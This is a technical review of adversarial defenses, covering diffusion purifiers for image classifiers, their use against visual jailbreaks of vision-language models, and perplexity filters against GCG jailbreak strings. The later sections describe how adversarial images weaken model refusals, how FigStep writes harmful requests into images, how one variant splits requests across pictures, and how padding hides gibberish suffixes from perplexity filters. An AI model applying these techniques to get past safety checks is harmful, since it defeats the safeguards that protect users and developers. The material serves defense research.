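Kassis and colleagues also found faults in all the earlier programs for computing full gradients through diffusion purifiers. For example, a widely used software library rounds the time values, so a program could evaluate the denoising network at slightly different times when computing the gradient than when purifying the image. Other programs averaged over too few runs, or missed some of the ways the input affects a guided purifier such as GDMP. Kassis and colleagues fixed these problems and tested 256 CIFAR-10 images on WideResNet-70-16, again with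 changes of up to 8 out of 255. The table gives robust accuracy under two rules: the attacker wins if any of ten purified copies fools the classifier, or only if the majority label is wrong.

| Attack | DiffPure, any of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any of ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| PGD with DiffHammer's gradient code | 36.91% | not tested | 31.05% | not tested |
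| AutoAttack with corrected gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

Versions of DiffAttack and DiffHammer with corrected gradients lowered DiffPure's any-of-ten score further, to 15.63% and 10.16% respectively. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences this small to random variation.

Much of the drop to 17% comes from the ten-try rule. In a short attack with corrected gradients and one purification per image, DiffPure still scored 48.05%, about the same as in the tests by Lee and Kim and by Li and colleagues. Kassis and colleagues present this as a large improvement over the 62.11% reported by Liu and colleagues, but that score is for a version of DiffPure that Liu and colleagues had retrained on attacks. The original version scored 55.96% in the same test and 48.93% under a longer attack. The gradient corrections seem to matter more under the ten-try rule, where the comparable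 score fell from 36.91% to 17.19%, although the two tests also used different attacks.

Kassis and colleagues suggest purifying several copies of each image and choosing the most common label, so that an attacker can't succeed by getting just one copy misclassified. This more than doubles DiffPure's score, to 39.45%, but requires ten times as much purification. The voting defense also lacks the certificate that some smoothing defenses provide. On ImageNet, which contains larger photographs, a vote among eight copies kept 29.69% accuracy with WideResNet-50-2 and changes of up to 4 out of 255. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% for the same network and limit without voting.

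### Steering the purifier

The usual argument for DiffPure is that its output will look like a natural image whatever the attacker puts in. Kassis and colleagues quote an earlier result for the probability that an input $x$ produces the purified image $\hat{x}$:

$$\Pr(\hat{x} \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x})\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat{x}-x\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where $p$ is the density of natural images and $\alpha$ is short for $\alpha(t^*)$. The exponential favors outputs close to the input, while $p(\hat{x})$ makes unnatural ones unlikely. If adversarial noise is unnatural, it should rarely survive.

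This argument assumes a perfect denoiser. A real denoiser is a neural network that makes mistakes on some inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs just as they would with a classifier. A white-box attack changes $x$ to lower the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label after purification. By the chain rule, the gradient of that average passes through every denoising step, so the attack searches for an input that makes the purifier itself produce misleading images. This breaks the assumption that attackers can't steer the correction.

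Kassis and colleagues state this as a theorem, in notation that suggests the attacker changes the denoiser's weights. The weights actually stay fixed, and the attacker changes only the input, which determines what the network does at each step. The theorem explains how an attack can work through the purifier, but not how much influence a change of 8 out of 255 can have. That influence has to be measured in experiments, and DiffPure's 39.45% under majority voting indicates that it is limited.

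MimicDiffusion is a more extreme test of the argument because it builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the attacker's pixels never enter the output directly. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67% with WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the original tests had not computed gradients through the guidance. When they included those gradients, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purified copies of each image, and to 2.73% if a single wrong copy counted as a failure.

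### The low-frequency attack

Majority voting helps because attacks usually change each pixel separately, and the purifier's noise hides many of these changes. To get past the vote, Kassis and colleagues developed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels. Suppose an attacker shifts 100 neighboring color values by 0.06 in the same direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 hides the shift in any one value. But the noise is independent for each value, so its average over all 100 has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, and the shift is still detectable.

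On CIFAR-10, with a majority vote over 128 purified copies, this attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% with WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with WideResNet-70-16. On ImageNet, accuracy was 0% with all three classifiers tested.

These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the attacker is restricted differently. Kassis and colleagues limit a perceptual distance called LPIPS rather than the change to each color value, so individual color values can change by more than 8 out of 255. LPIPS compares two images using the internal features of an image-recognition network. They take their limit of 0.05 from earlier research, which they cite as evidence that people won't notice changes of this size.

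Kassis and colleagues found that the attack also reduced the accuracy of DiffPure combined with an adversarially trained classifier to 0.78%. The attack breaks a limit on pixel values, so its success doesn't mean that DiffPure gives no protection within that limit. But a defender who cares about what people notice can't dismiss the attack for that reason.

### TARO's reply

In May 2026, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, reported a diffusion purifier that survives the low-frequency attack much better. DiffPure adds noise once and then removes it, whereas TARO improves the image over many rounds. In each round, the basic version makes a lightly noised copy and a heavily noised one, and denoises both. The heavily noised copy should retain less of the attack but also loses detail. The lightly noised copy keeps more of both. TARO then moves the image toward

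$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c),$$

where $u_c$ is the coarse result from the heavily noised copy, $u_f$ is the finer result from the other, and $\gamma$ controls how much detail to restore. Against changes of up to 8 out of 255, robust accuracy was about 87% at $\gamma = 1.5$ but only 56% at $\gamma = 3$, where the correction probably amplified errors as well as detail.

The version of TARO that Wesego and Rooshenas tested against the low-frequency attack also includes AAOpt, their earlier purifier, which uses a second network trained to recognize the changes that attacks make. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, TARO with AAOpt kept 90.10% accuracy, while a version of DiffPure fell to 0%. AAOpt alone kept 85.41%, so most of the improvement over DiffPure did not depend on TARO's new method. The test used three trials of 64 images each, and the lead over AAOpt alone is about three images per trial.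 Wesego and Rooshenas did not report a low-frequency result for TARO without AAOpt.

Basic TARO also looks less robust when the attack uses more accurate gradients. It scored 88.27% against a PGD attack that used a one-step approximation of the purifier's gradient, but 71.09% against AutoAttack with gradients through the full process, on 128 images. The hybrid scored 86.91% and 87.50% in the same two tests.

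Wesego and Rooshenas show that an incomplete gradient can make this kind of purifier look more robust than it is. Each round of purification uses a gradient to update the image, so an attacker must compute how that gradient changes with the input. An attack program can easily treat it as a constant by mistake. CLIPure is another purifier that works in rounds. Its two versions were reported to have robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%, but both fell to 0% when Wesego and Rooshenas corrected this error in the attack.

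All the results for TARO come from its designers. DiffPure's original 71% also came from its designers, who had tried to attack their own system thoroughly, but the figure fell below 50% once other researchers computed better gradients. Surviving an independent attack with full gradients, repeated submissions and more than 64 images would be much stronger evidence that TARO withstands the low-frequency attack.

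## What purification actually does to an image

DiffPure's robust accuracy fell as attacks improved, but an undefended classifier gets almost nothing right under the same attacks, so the purifier must do something useful. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested two explanations and found that neither accounts for the robustness they measured. The first, which DiffPure's designers believed, is that purification recovers a picture close to the clean original. The second, looser explanation is that purification makes attacked images, as a group, resemble clean ones again.

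### Distance from the clean image

Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images at the usual limit of 8 out of 255 and measured their straight-line distance from the clean originals before and after purification. With DDPM, a standard diffusion sampler that adds fresh noise at every denoising step, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. The largest change to any single color value grew about tenfold. A standard visual similarity score, where identical images score 1, dropped from 0.965 to 0.796. On ImageNet, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7.

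The same thing happened when Liu and Wei replaced the attack with random noise of the same size, so the purifier is not reacting to anything adversarial. The purifier changes every image, including clean ones, by more than the attacker does. Purification brought images closer to the original only when the noise was much larger. For example, an image that noise had moved 16.1 away from the original was 9.3 away after purification.

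Chen and Lu (2025) measured similar damage on ImageNet in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*. Images purified by DiffPure had a similarity score of 0.73, compared with 0.93 for a purifier that Chen and Lu trained to reconstruct clean images directly. They argue that a diffusion model pulls an unfamiliar picture toward its training data, even when the classifier would have recognized the original. They did not take the purifier into account when creating their attacks, so their results are weak evidence about which design is safer.

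Liu and Wei's results fit the looser explanation better, but only in part. They compared whole sets of images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets have more similar statistics in the features of an image-recognition network. Purification brought the attacked set closer to the clean set, but the purifiers that brought it closest were not the most robust. One version skips DiffPure's initial noising and only denoises. When Liu and Wei raised its number of denoising steps from 20 to 150, its FID worsened from 0.150 to 0.201, yet its robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0% in a test where the attacker knew all the random draws. Distance in the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, did not predict robustness any better.

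This doesn't contradict DiffPure's theorem, because FID only crudely approximates the divergence the theorem uses. But it shows that a purifier's output can look more like the training data without being safer to classify.

### Randomness that hides the attack

Liu and Wei trace the measured robustness to two sources, the larger of which is randomness. When they purified one image repeatedly with different random draws, the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of 0.22. When they kept the draws fixed and varied the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93. The random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as input changes of the size an attacker is allowed to make.

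The random draws in purification make the attacker's search much harder, because the best change to an image for one set of draws is nearly useless for another. The correlation between attacks computed under two different sets was 0.08. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several draws, but averaging over 15 gave a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on the draws used in the test. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 71.9% under a plain gradient attack, 59.3% with averaging, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same draws.

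A simple geometric model explains why poor alignment with the adversarial direction weakens an attack so much. Suppose one direction is far more harmful than the rest, and a change fools the classifier only if it goes far enough in that direction. On the sphere of all changes of a given size, the successful ones then form a cap around that direction. Liu and Wei checked this on a bare classifier by gradually turning random changes toward the adversarial one. Accuracy stayed high and then dropped abruptly, typically falling from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the full turn.

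The tests that Liu and colleagues, a separate group, ran with attackers who knew the draws point the same way. For their DDPM version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the results by stage were:

| Draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Initial noise only | 45.4% |
| Denoising noise only | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

DiffPure's designers credited the initial noise with removing the attack, but revealing that noise to the attacker weakened the defense by only two points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the purifier mostly avoids the most effective attack direction and is weak at removing the attack.

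The two groups disagree about whether evading attacks through randomness counts as robustness. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking. Liu and colleagues reply with an experiment in which the attacker knew 128 possible sets of random draws and had to find one change that worked against all of them. That change raised the classifier's error much less than a change aimed at a single known set. The attack took only one step, so a longer search might have done better, but the result suggests that randomness hinders an attacker who gets one try and can't predict the draws.

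Some changes also work across many random draws, and even across purifiers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, Wang and colleagues computed attacks on a small purifier with three denoising steps, then tried them on other purifiers without adjusting them. With changes of up to 4 out of 255 on ImageNet-style photographs, 63.6% of these attacks succeeded against DiffPure, compared with 6.0% of attacks that ignored purification. When BPDA, the method that had broken PixelDefend, was used on the same small purifier, only 15.8% of the resulting attacks succeeded.

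BPDA's weakness here also casts doubt on part of Liu and Wei's evidence. They lacked the computing resources for full gradients on ImageNet, so they used BPDA and reported 63.7% robust accuracy with random draws and 29.5% with fixed ones. Both figures are probably too high, and they are a poor basis for estimating how much of the protection on large photographs comes from randomness.

### Shrinking the differences between images

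Even with every random draw fixed, about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images survived the attack. Liu and Wei attribute this to compression, meaning that purification shrinks the differences between similar inputs. They purified a cloud of slightly altered copies of one image, with an average radius of 1.00, using the same draws for every copy. The cloud moved away from the original image, but its radius shrank to 0.24. When the draws varied, the radius grew to 3.28.

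An attacked image and its clean original can therefore end up close to each other even though both have moved away from where the original was. The classifier sees nearly the same picture in either case, and if it labels the purified clean image correctly, it will probably label the attacked one correctly too. Liu and Wei measure the effect with a compression rate,

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta) - f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

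where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\eta$ is a small change to it, and $f_\xi$ is the purifier with its random draws $\xi$ held fixed. At a rate of 0.23, a change of 8 out of 255 has roughly the force of a change of 2 out of 255 by the time it reaches the classifier.

To test this account, Liu and Wei measured how large a change the bare classifier could withstand on each purified clean image. They combined this with the compression rate to predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. The table compares three versions at 100 denoising steps, including DDIM, a sampler that adds no noise while denoising.

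| Version | FID to clean images | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.140 | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising only | 0.184 | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.145 | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The version with the strongest compression was the most robust, although its output was the least like the clean set. The predictions are good for such a simple theory, but two of the three are too high. One likely reason is that Liu and Wei estimated the compression rate from random changes, while an attacker can look for directions that the purifier shrinks less. They tested only diffusion models that work directly on pixels, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

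Wang and colleagues studied the same process one color value at a time. They added several random noise patterns to an image, purified each version, and recorded how each value in the output changed. Some values barely moved, which would mean that the purifier had canceled the noise. Many more shifted in a consistent direction whether the noise had raised or lowered them. They conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths or redirects it. Their conclusion is based on maps of the responses to random noise, so it is weaker evidence than the distance measurements, but it fits the picture of a cloud that shrinks around a new center.

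### Changes along the manifold

Compression affects some directions more than others. Natural images vary in far fewer independent ways than their thousands of color values would allow. Liu and Wei cite an estimate of about 30 independent directions for CIFAR-100, a related dataset. These few directions run along the manifold of natural images, and the thousands of others lead off it.

Liu and Wei work out the consequences for data with a bell-curve distribution. If the purifier repeatedly moves an image a small step $h$ along the gradient of the log density, each step multiplies a change in a given direction by

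$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the data in that direction. Suppose $h$ is 0.001, the variance is 1 along the manifold, and it is 0.01 off the manifold. After 100 steps, a change along the manifold keeps about 90% of its size, while a change off it has all but vanished.

Real diffusion models behaved similarly. When Liu and Wei followed a random change through the denoising steps, it shrank quickly at first and then hardly at all, as the remainder came to lie along the manifold. Almost all of the shrinkage happened during denoising, and the initial noising shrinks differences by a tenth at most.

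Purification helps against pixel noise because nearly all of that noise points off the manifold. It does little against an attacker who can turn one plausible image into another. The attacks on Defense-GAN that searched among the generator's own images exploited this weakness. A fluent jailbreak is a close parallel, since its wording is already ordinary text.

Blur, warping and stickers are a practical test of purification because they change a picture in ways that small added noise can't imitate. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks a classifier of German traffic signs with all three. Average accuracy under attack was 33.8% with adversarial training, 43.2% with standard purification and 70.8% with the paper's own purifier, which has to be told which kind of change to expect. The paper points out that a blurred or warped image can be so far from the original, pixel by pixel, that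 clean images of several classes are equally near. A purifier that only looks for a likely image nearby may then produce an image of the wrong sign.

### The case for realistic output

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that closeness to natural images does protect models. It tests codecs, programs that compress an image and then reconstruct it, as a defense for ImageNet classifiers. Some modern codecs have a realism setting. At a low setting, the reconstruction stays as close as possible to the original pixels and tends to look smeared. At a high setting, the codec generates plausible detail, such as leaf texture on a tree, to make the output harder to tell from a real photograph.

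Raising the realism setting made attacks harder. Under the best adaptive attack that Räber and colleagues found for each setting, with changes of up to 8 out of 255, accuracy with the CRDR codec was 21.18% at high realism and 8.60% at low realism. With MRIC, another adjustable codec, it was 21.10% and 12.20%. The best attack against high-realism CRDR used gradients computed at a lower realism setting.

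Most of these attacks took only ten steps, however. Räber and colleagues also ran longer ones on 5,000 images, using CRDR's true gradients:

| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Accuracy was higher at high realism throughout, but 6% is of little use to a defender, and accuracy was still falling when the test ended. At the smaller limit of 4 out of 255, accuracy after 400 steps was 19.22% at high realism and 7.68% at low realism.

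Before any attack, CRDR's clean accuracy is 62% at high realism and only 46% at low realism, because the classifier does poorly on smeared images. This accounts for only part of the gap under attack, because at 4/255 the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, while the low-realism version kept 17%.

Räber and colleagues argue that hidden gradients don't explain the difference. The classifier's error was about equally jagged around attacked images at both settings, though roughly six times more jagged than without a codec. They also attacked CRDR through a smooth network trained to imitate it. At high realism, this attack left 26.64% accuracy after 100 steps, while the attack using the true gradients left 8.86%, so the true gradients were usable. The same kind of substitute had revealed false robustness in another codec, which kept 79% accuracy under a direct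 attack but almost none under the indirect one. Räber and colleagues still found some gradient masking in CRDR when they ran images through it several times, and they did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds.

These results are hard to reconcile with Liu and Wei's finding that FID doesn't predict robustness, since Räber and colleagues define realism as closeness to the distribution of natural images. Perhaps realism helps mainly by producing images the classifier can label correctly. Liu and Wei's account requires a good purifier both to do this and to shrink the attacker's changes, and the higher clean accuracy of realistic codecs suggests that they are better at the first. Räber and colleagues did not measure how much their codecs shrink the changes, so their experiments can't separate the two effects.

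The changes that got through CRDR followed the structure of the picture, gathering along the edges of objects. At high realism, they could also alter the texture that the codec generated while the image still looked natural. A defense that blocks changes off the manifold more effectively than changes along it would produce this pattern.

Realistic output also failed to help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained models, and every model lost accuracy, with and without an attack. The most robust model at 4/255 dropped from 70.7% to 66.8%. Räber and colleagues leave the cause open. The codec may discard features that these models had learned to rely on, or the models may be too closely fitted to uncompressed ImageNet pictures.

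## Purifying images shown to vision-language models

A vision-language model's image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, called image tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text prompt. An attacker can therefore use a picture to weaken an aligned model's refusals, and a developer can purify that picture with tools that researchers built for classifiers.

### A picture that weakens refusals

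Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) reported an early attack of this kind in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They altered a photograph of a panda until MiniGPT-4, an open-weight model, became more likely to produce a small set of derogatory sentences. With the altered photograph in the prompt, the model also complied more often with harmful requests on subjects the sentences didn't cover.

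Qi and colleagues tested this attack on MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions, sampling ten answers to each and judging them by hand. Changing each color value in the image by at most 16 out of 255 raised the model's compliance with requests about violence and crime from 50% to 80%. MiniGPT-4 was clearly weakly aligned already, but the attack also worked on a model with stronger safety training. That model, a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, gave toxic output on 9% of test prompts without an attack and 52% with one.

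Images are convenient to attack because color values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow gradients directly. When Qi and colleagues tried the same attack with text tokens instead of an image, it took about 12 times as much computation and had less effect.

They then tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model. They used 1,225 prompts meant to provoke toxic text and measured the share of answers that an automatic classifier rated as toxic in at least one of six ways. With an unaltered picture, 34.8% of answers were rated toxic. The table gives noise levels on a scale where 1 is pure noise.

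| Limit on the attacker's change | No purifier | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| None | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that purification brings toxicity back to the level of an unaltered image. That fairly describes the middle column, but at the lowest noise level the two smallest attacks still produced toxic answers about half the time. More noise didn't reliably help, and a defender has to pick one setting without knowing how large the attack will be.

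The test is also weak evidence about determined attackers, because Qi and colleagues computed their pictures against MiniGPT-4 without the purifier. They warn that an adaptive attack might defeat the purifier. They add that purification can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who runs it privately can leave the purifier out.

### DiffPure-VLM

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) found that plain random noise also weakens a model's alignment, which is a likely reason why purified pictures can remain unsafe. On the same toxicity test, adding moderate Gaussian noise to a clean picture raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 34.8% to 44.1%. Attacked pictures purified with a light version of DiffPure gave 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5% for attack limits of 16, 32 and 64 out of 255, so the purifier brought the rate down only to about that of a noisy picture.

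Wang and colleagues infer that light purification converts an attack into something close to Gaussian noise. They support this by showing that the changes left in the purified picture roughly follow a bell curve. This is weak support because an attack depends on how the changes are arranged, and a histogram doesn't show where each one is. They also found that the image encoder's features for noisy clean pictures were closer to those for purified pictures than to those for attacked ones. Their strongest evidence is the near-identical toxicity rates.

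Their defense, DiffPure-VLM, adapts the model to the purifier. They fine-tuned three models on safety examples and ordinary questions, adding random noise to most of the images, and then lightly purified input images before passing them to the models. The table shows toxicity rates for attacks that change pixel values by up to 32 out of 255.

| Fine-tuned model | Clean picture | Attacked | Attacked, then purified |
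|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Fine-tuning and purification both matter. Fine-tuning more than halved MiniGPT-4's rate on clean images, but without the purifier the attack still pushed it above 50%. Light purification was too weak against perturbations of up to 64/255, leaving MiniGPT-4 at 30.3%. Doubling the diffusion steps lowered that to 10.6%, although InternVL2 stayed several points above its clean rate.

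The purified images were unusual enough to make the original models less safe, and Wang and colleagues had to train the models to cope with them. This undercuts the idea that a purifier turns an input back into one the model already handles well. Wang and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' attack, which does not account for a purifier.

### Which results faced an adaptive attacker

Of the 2025 and 2026 purifiers discussed here, DiffCAP is the only one whose paper includes attacks designed around the purifier. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed DiffCAP to use only as much noise as each picture needs. It adds noise in small steps and runs the image encoder after each one. Once two successive encoder outputs are nearly the same (a cosine similarity of 0.96), it stops adding noise and uses a diffusion model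 to clean up the picture.

Fu and colleagues attacked DiffCAP with BPDA, the method that broke PixelDefend, and with a version of BPDA that averages gradients over three random runs. Both attacks could change color values by up to 8 out of 255. After purification, LLaVA's accuracy on general questions about photographs was 69.9% for pictures that had not been attacked, 65.4% under BPDA and 66.9% under the averaged version.

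These figures probably overstate the defense's strength, because BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers. Averaging made the attack weaker in four of Fu and colleagues' eight comparisons, though it should have helped the attacker. Either they had not tuned the attack well or 100 pictures per dataset were too few to show the effect of averaging. An attack with full gradients through the denoising steps would be a much harder test.

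Fu and colleagues also prove that enough noise restores the original classification of an attacked picture. Their proof requires

$$\sigma > \frac{2\,\|\epsilon_{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the picture, $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's change, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ are those of the right class and the runner-up when the classifier sees a noisy clean picture. Suppose the attacker shifts every color value of a 224-by-224 picture by just 2 out of 255, and the classifier is right 99% of the time. The noise would then need a standard deviation of about 2.6, on a scale where colors run from −1 to 1. That is roughly ten times what DiffPure adds at the setting Fu and colleagues use for comparison, and DiffCAP typically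 adds less than DiffPure. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments. It also concerns class labels, and a refusal isn't one.

For jailbreaks, Fu and colleagues ran only a small test with Qi and colleagues' attack. MiniGPT-4 gave policy-violating answers to 16 of 40 harmful prompts with a clean picture, 24 with an attacked one and 14 after purification. They describe no adaptive attack for this test, and their adaptive results cover only captions and factual answers. They leave a fuller study of jailbreaks to later work.

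*CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. It uses an image-editing diffusion model trained on pairs of attacked and clean pictures, and adds a protective text prefix to the user's question. Some of the tested attacks try to force a caption of the attacker's choice. These succeeded up to 100% of the time without a defense and never with CoDefend. But DiffPure also reduced their success rate to zero, and all of the attacks came from earlier papers and did not target CoDefend. None of the tests measured refusals.

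*Leave My Images Alone* (2026) suggests that an attack designed without the defense in mind is easy to stop. The paper presents a way for people to alter their own photographs so that vision-language models refuse to analyze them. In this setting, purification helps someone who wants to analyze the photographs anyway. Two steps of DiffPure cut the refusal rate from above 90% to nearly zero. A small amount of plain Gaussian noise did the same with slightly less damage to the model's accuracy, so removing this perturbation is not much of an achievement for a diffusion model.

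There is still little research on defenses. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion models in attacks and defenses, lists ten papers on attacking vision-language models and one diffusion-based defense for multimodal language models.

### The cost of reading text in pictures

A classifier can often recognize a dog after a purifier has redrawn its fur. Text is easier to damage, because a few changed strokes can turn one word into another. Fu and colleagues measured the effect of purification on clean pictures, using 500 each from VQAv2, whose questions cover photographs in general, and TextVQA, whose questions require reading words in the pictures.

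| Model and questions | No purifier | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, general | 74.5% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, reading text | 37.1% | 20.9% | 28.3% |
| OpenFlamingo, general | 48.5% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| OpenFlamingo, reading text | 23.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |

On images that had not been attacked, DiffPure reduced LLaVA's correct answers by about a tenth on general questions and by more than two fifths on questions that required reading. DiffCAP roughly halved these losses, but they are still large for a user whom nobody is attacking. The tradeoff looks better under attack. With perturbations limited to 4 out of 255, LLaVA answered none of the reading questions correctly without a purifier and 28.9% with DiffCAP.

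Purification can also do more harm than the attack. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the model BLIP answered 62% of questions about attacked pictures correctly, but only 50% after DiffPure cleaned the pictures. On unattacked pictures, DiffPure lowered a standard score for caption quality by 10% to 17%, depending on the model, while CoDefend lowered it by 4% to 6%.

None of these studies reports how well a model reads charts, screenshots or scanned documents after purification. The nearest figures come from Wang and colleagues' test of random noise without a purifier, in which InternVL2's score for reading text fell from 71.9 to 66.8 and its score for mathematics from 65.4 to 53.5. Their diffusion model gives reason to expect trouble with purified pictures too, because it accepts only pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. A screenshot 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to less than a seventh of its width,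 and a letter 15 pixels wide becomes two pixels wide. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the resizing may introduce artifacts. This loss of detail could matter more than anything in the table above for an assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen.

A defender could limit the damage by altering less of the picture. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) blanked out short runs of image tokens in an attacked picture and found that most made no difference, but a few were essential to the attack. Their defense scores each token by how strongly it affects the model's internal state just before the first word of the answer, then deletes the highest-scoring tokens. They report attack success near zero for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, with little added computation. The method does not use the picture's likelihood. It assumes that the most influential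 tokens are the dangerous ones, which may not hold if the user has asked about a single line of small print. An attacker who knew the scoring rule could also try to spread the effect over more of the picture.

### Requests written inside images

*Localize and Neutralize* distinguishes attacks that perturb a picture almost invisibly from those that use visible text or layout. In *FigStep* (2023), an attack of the visible kind, the picture shows the harmful request as readable words, and the accompanying text prompt is innocuous. The attack exploits a gap in safety training, which may have taught a model to refuse a typed request but not the same request in a picture.

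Purification has nothing to correct when a harmful request is written as text in an image. Pictures of text are common in any large image collection, so a picture of a harmful sentence can be as ordinary as a photograph of a street sign. The meaning of the sentence barely affects how likely the pixels are. A purifier that preserves the content of pictures will therefore preserve the request.

A heavy enough purifier would make an attacker's words illegible, as DiffPure's results on TextVQA suggest, but it would do the same to receipts and road signs. Honest users would be affected more, because they have to work with whatever print is on the page, while an attacker can choose large, clear letters. How well purifiers stop these attacks can only be inferred, because Qi, Wang, Fu, Zhu and their colleagues all ran their purification tests on pixel perturbations.

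A more direct defense is to read the words in the picture and judge what they mean. According to *FigStep*, OpenAI introduced a tool that extracts text from pictures and checks it for harmful content, which made the attack much less effective. A later variant got past the check by splitting the request across several pictures that were harmless individually but harmful once the model combined them.

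## Perplexity filters against machine-made jailbreak strings

A likelihood test can't detect a harmful request written in ordinary words, whether a user types it or puts it in a picture. The automated jailbreaks that appeared in 2023 looked much easier to detect. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) by Andy Zou and colleagues, adds about 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps swapping them until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search doesn't select for readable text, so it usually produces a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Strings found on open models also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots.

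Developers who hope to reject such prompts without judging the requests in them usually use a perplexity filter, which rejects any prompt that is too unpredictable to a language model. Like purification, it works only if attacks are improbable inputs.

### How the filter works

For a prompt of $t$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

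If the scoring model gives each token in a string a probability of 1/20, the string's perplexity is 20, as if each token were drawn from 20 equally likely options.

Because perplexity is an average over the whole prompt, ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which 80 have probability 1/20 and 20 have probability 1/5,000. Its perplexity is

$$20^{0.8} \times 5000^{0.2} \approx 60,$$

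and many honest prompts score higher than that. With 500 ordinary tokens in front of the same 20 odd ones, the figure falls to about 25.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Don't Say No* on an attack similar to GCG. With Llama 2 as the scoring model, their attack prompts averaged a perplexity of about 9,800, compared with 402 for Wikipedia text. Putting an irrelevant passage before the prompts lowered the average to 790. With one version of Mistral as the scoring model, the padded prompts scored slightly lower than Wikipedia text. The comparison measured only perplexity, not how many of the padded prompts still worked.

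A windowed filter computes perplexity over short stretches of the prompt and judges the prompt by its worst stretch. In the example above, any window that lies wholly within the odd part scores 5,000. If the filter cuts the prompt into fixed blocks, though, a block may be half ordinary and half odd, and then it scores only about 316. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, avoid this by sliding a window of $W$ tokens along the prompt one token at a time and taking the maximum:

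$$\max_{s}\;\exp\left(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=s}^{s+W-1}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

Because the filter uses the maximum over windows, a long prompt has more chances than a short one to include a phrase that crosses the threshold.

### The first results

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that might have worked were above 200. The rest still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG's search starts from and didn't jailbreak anything.

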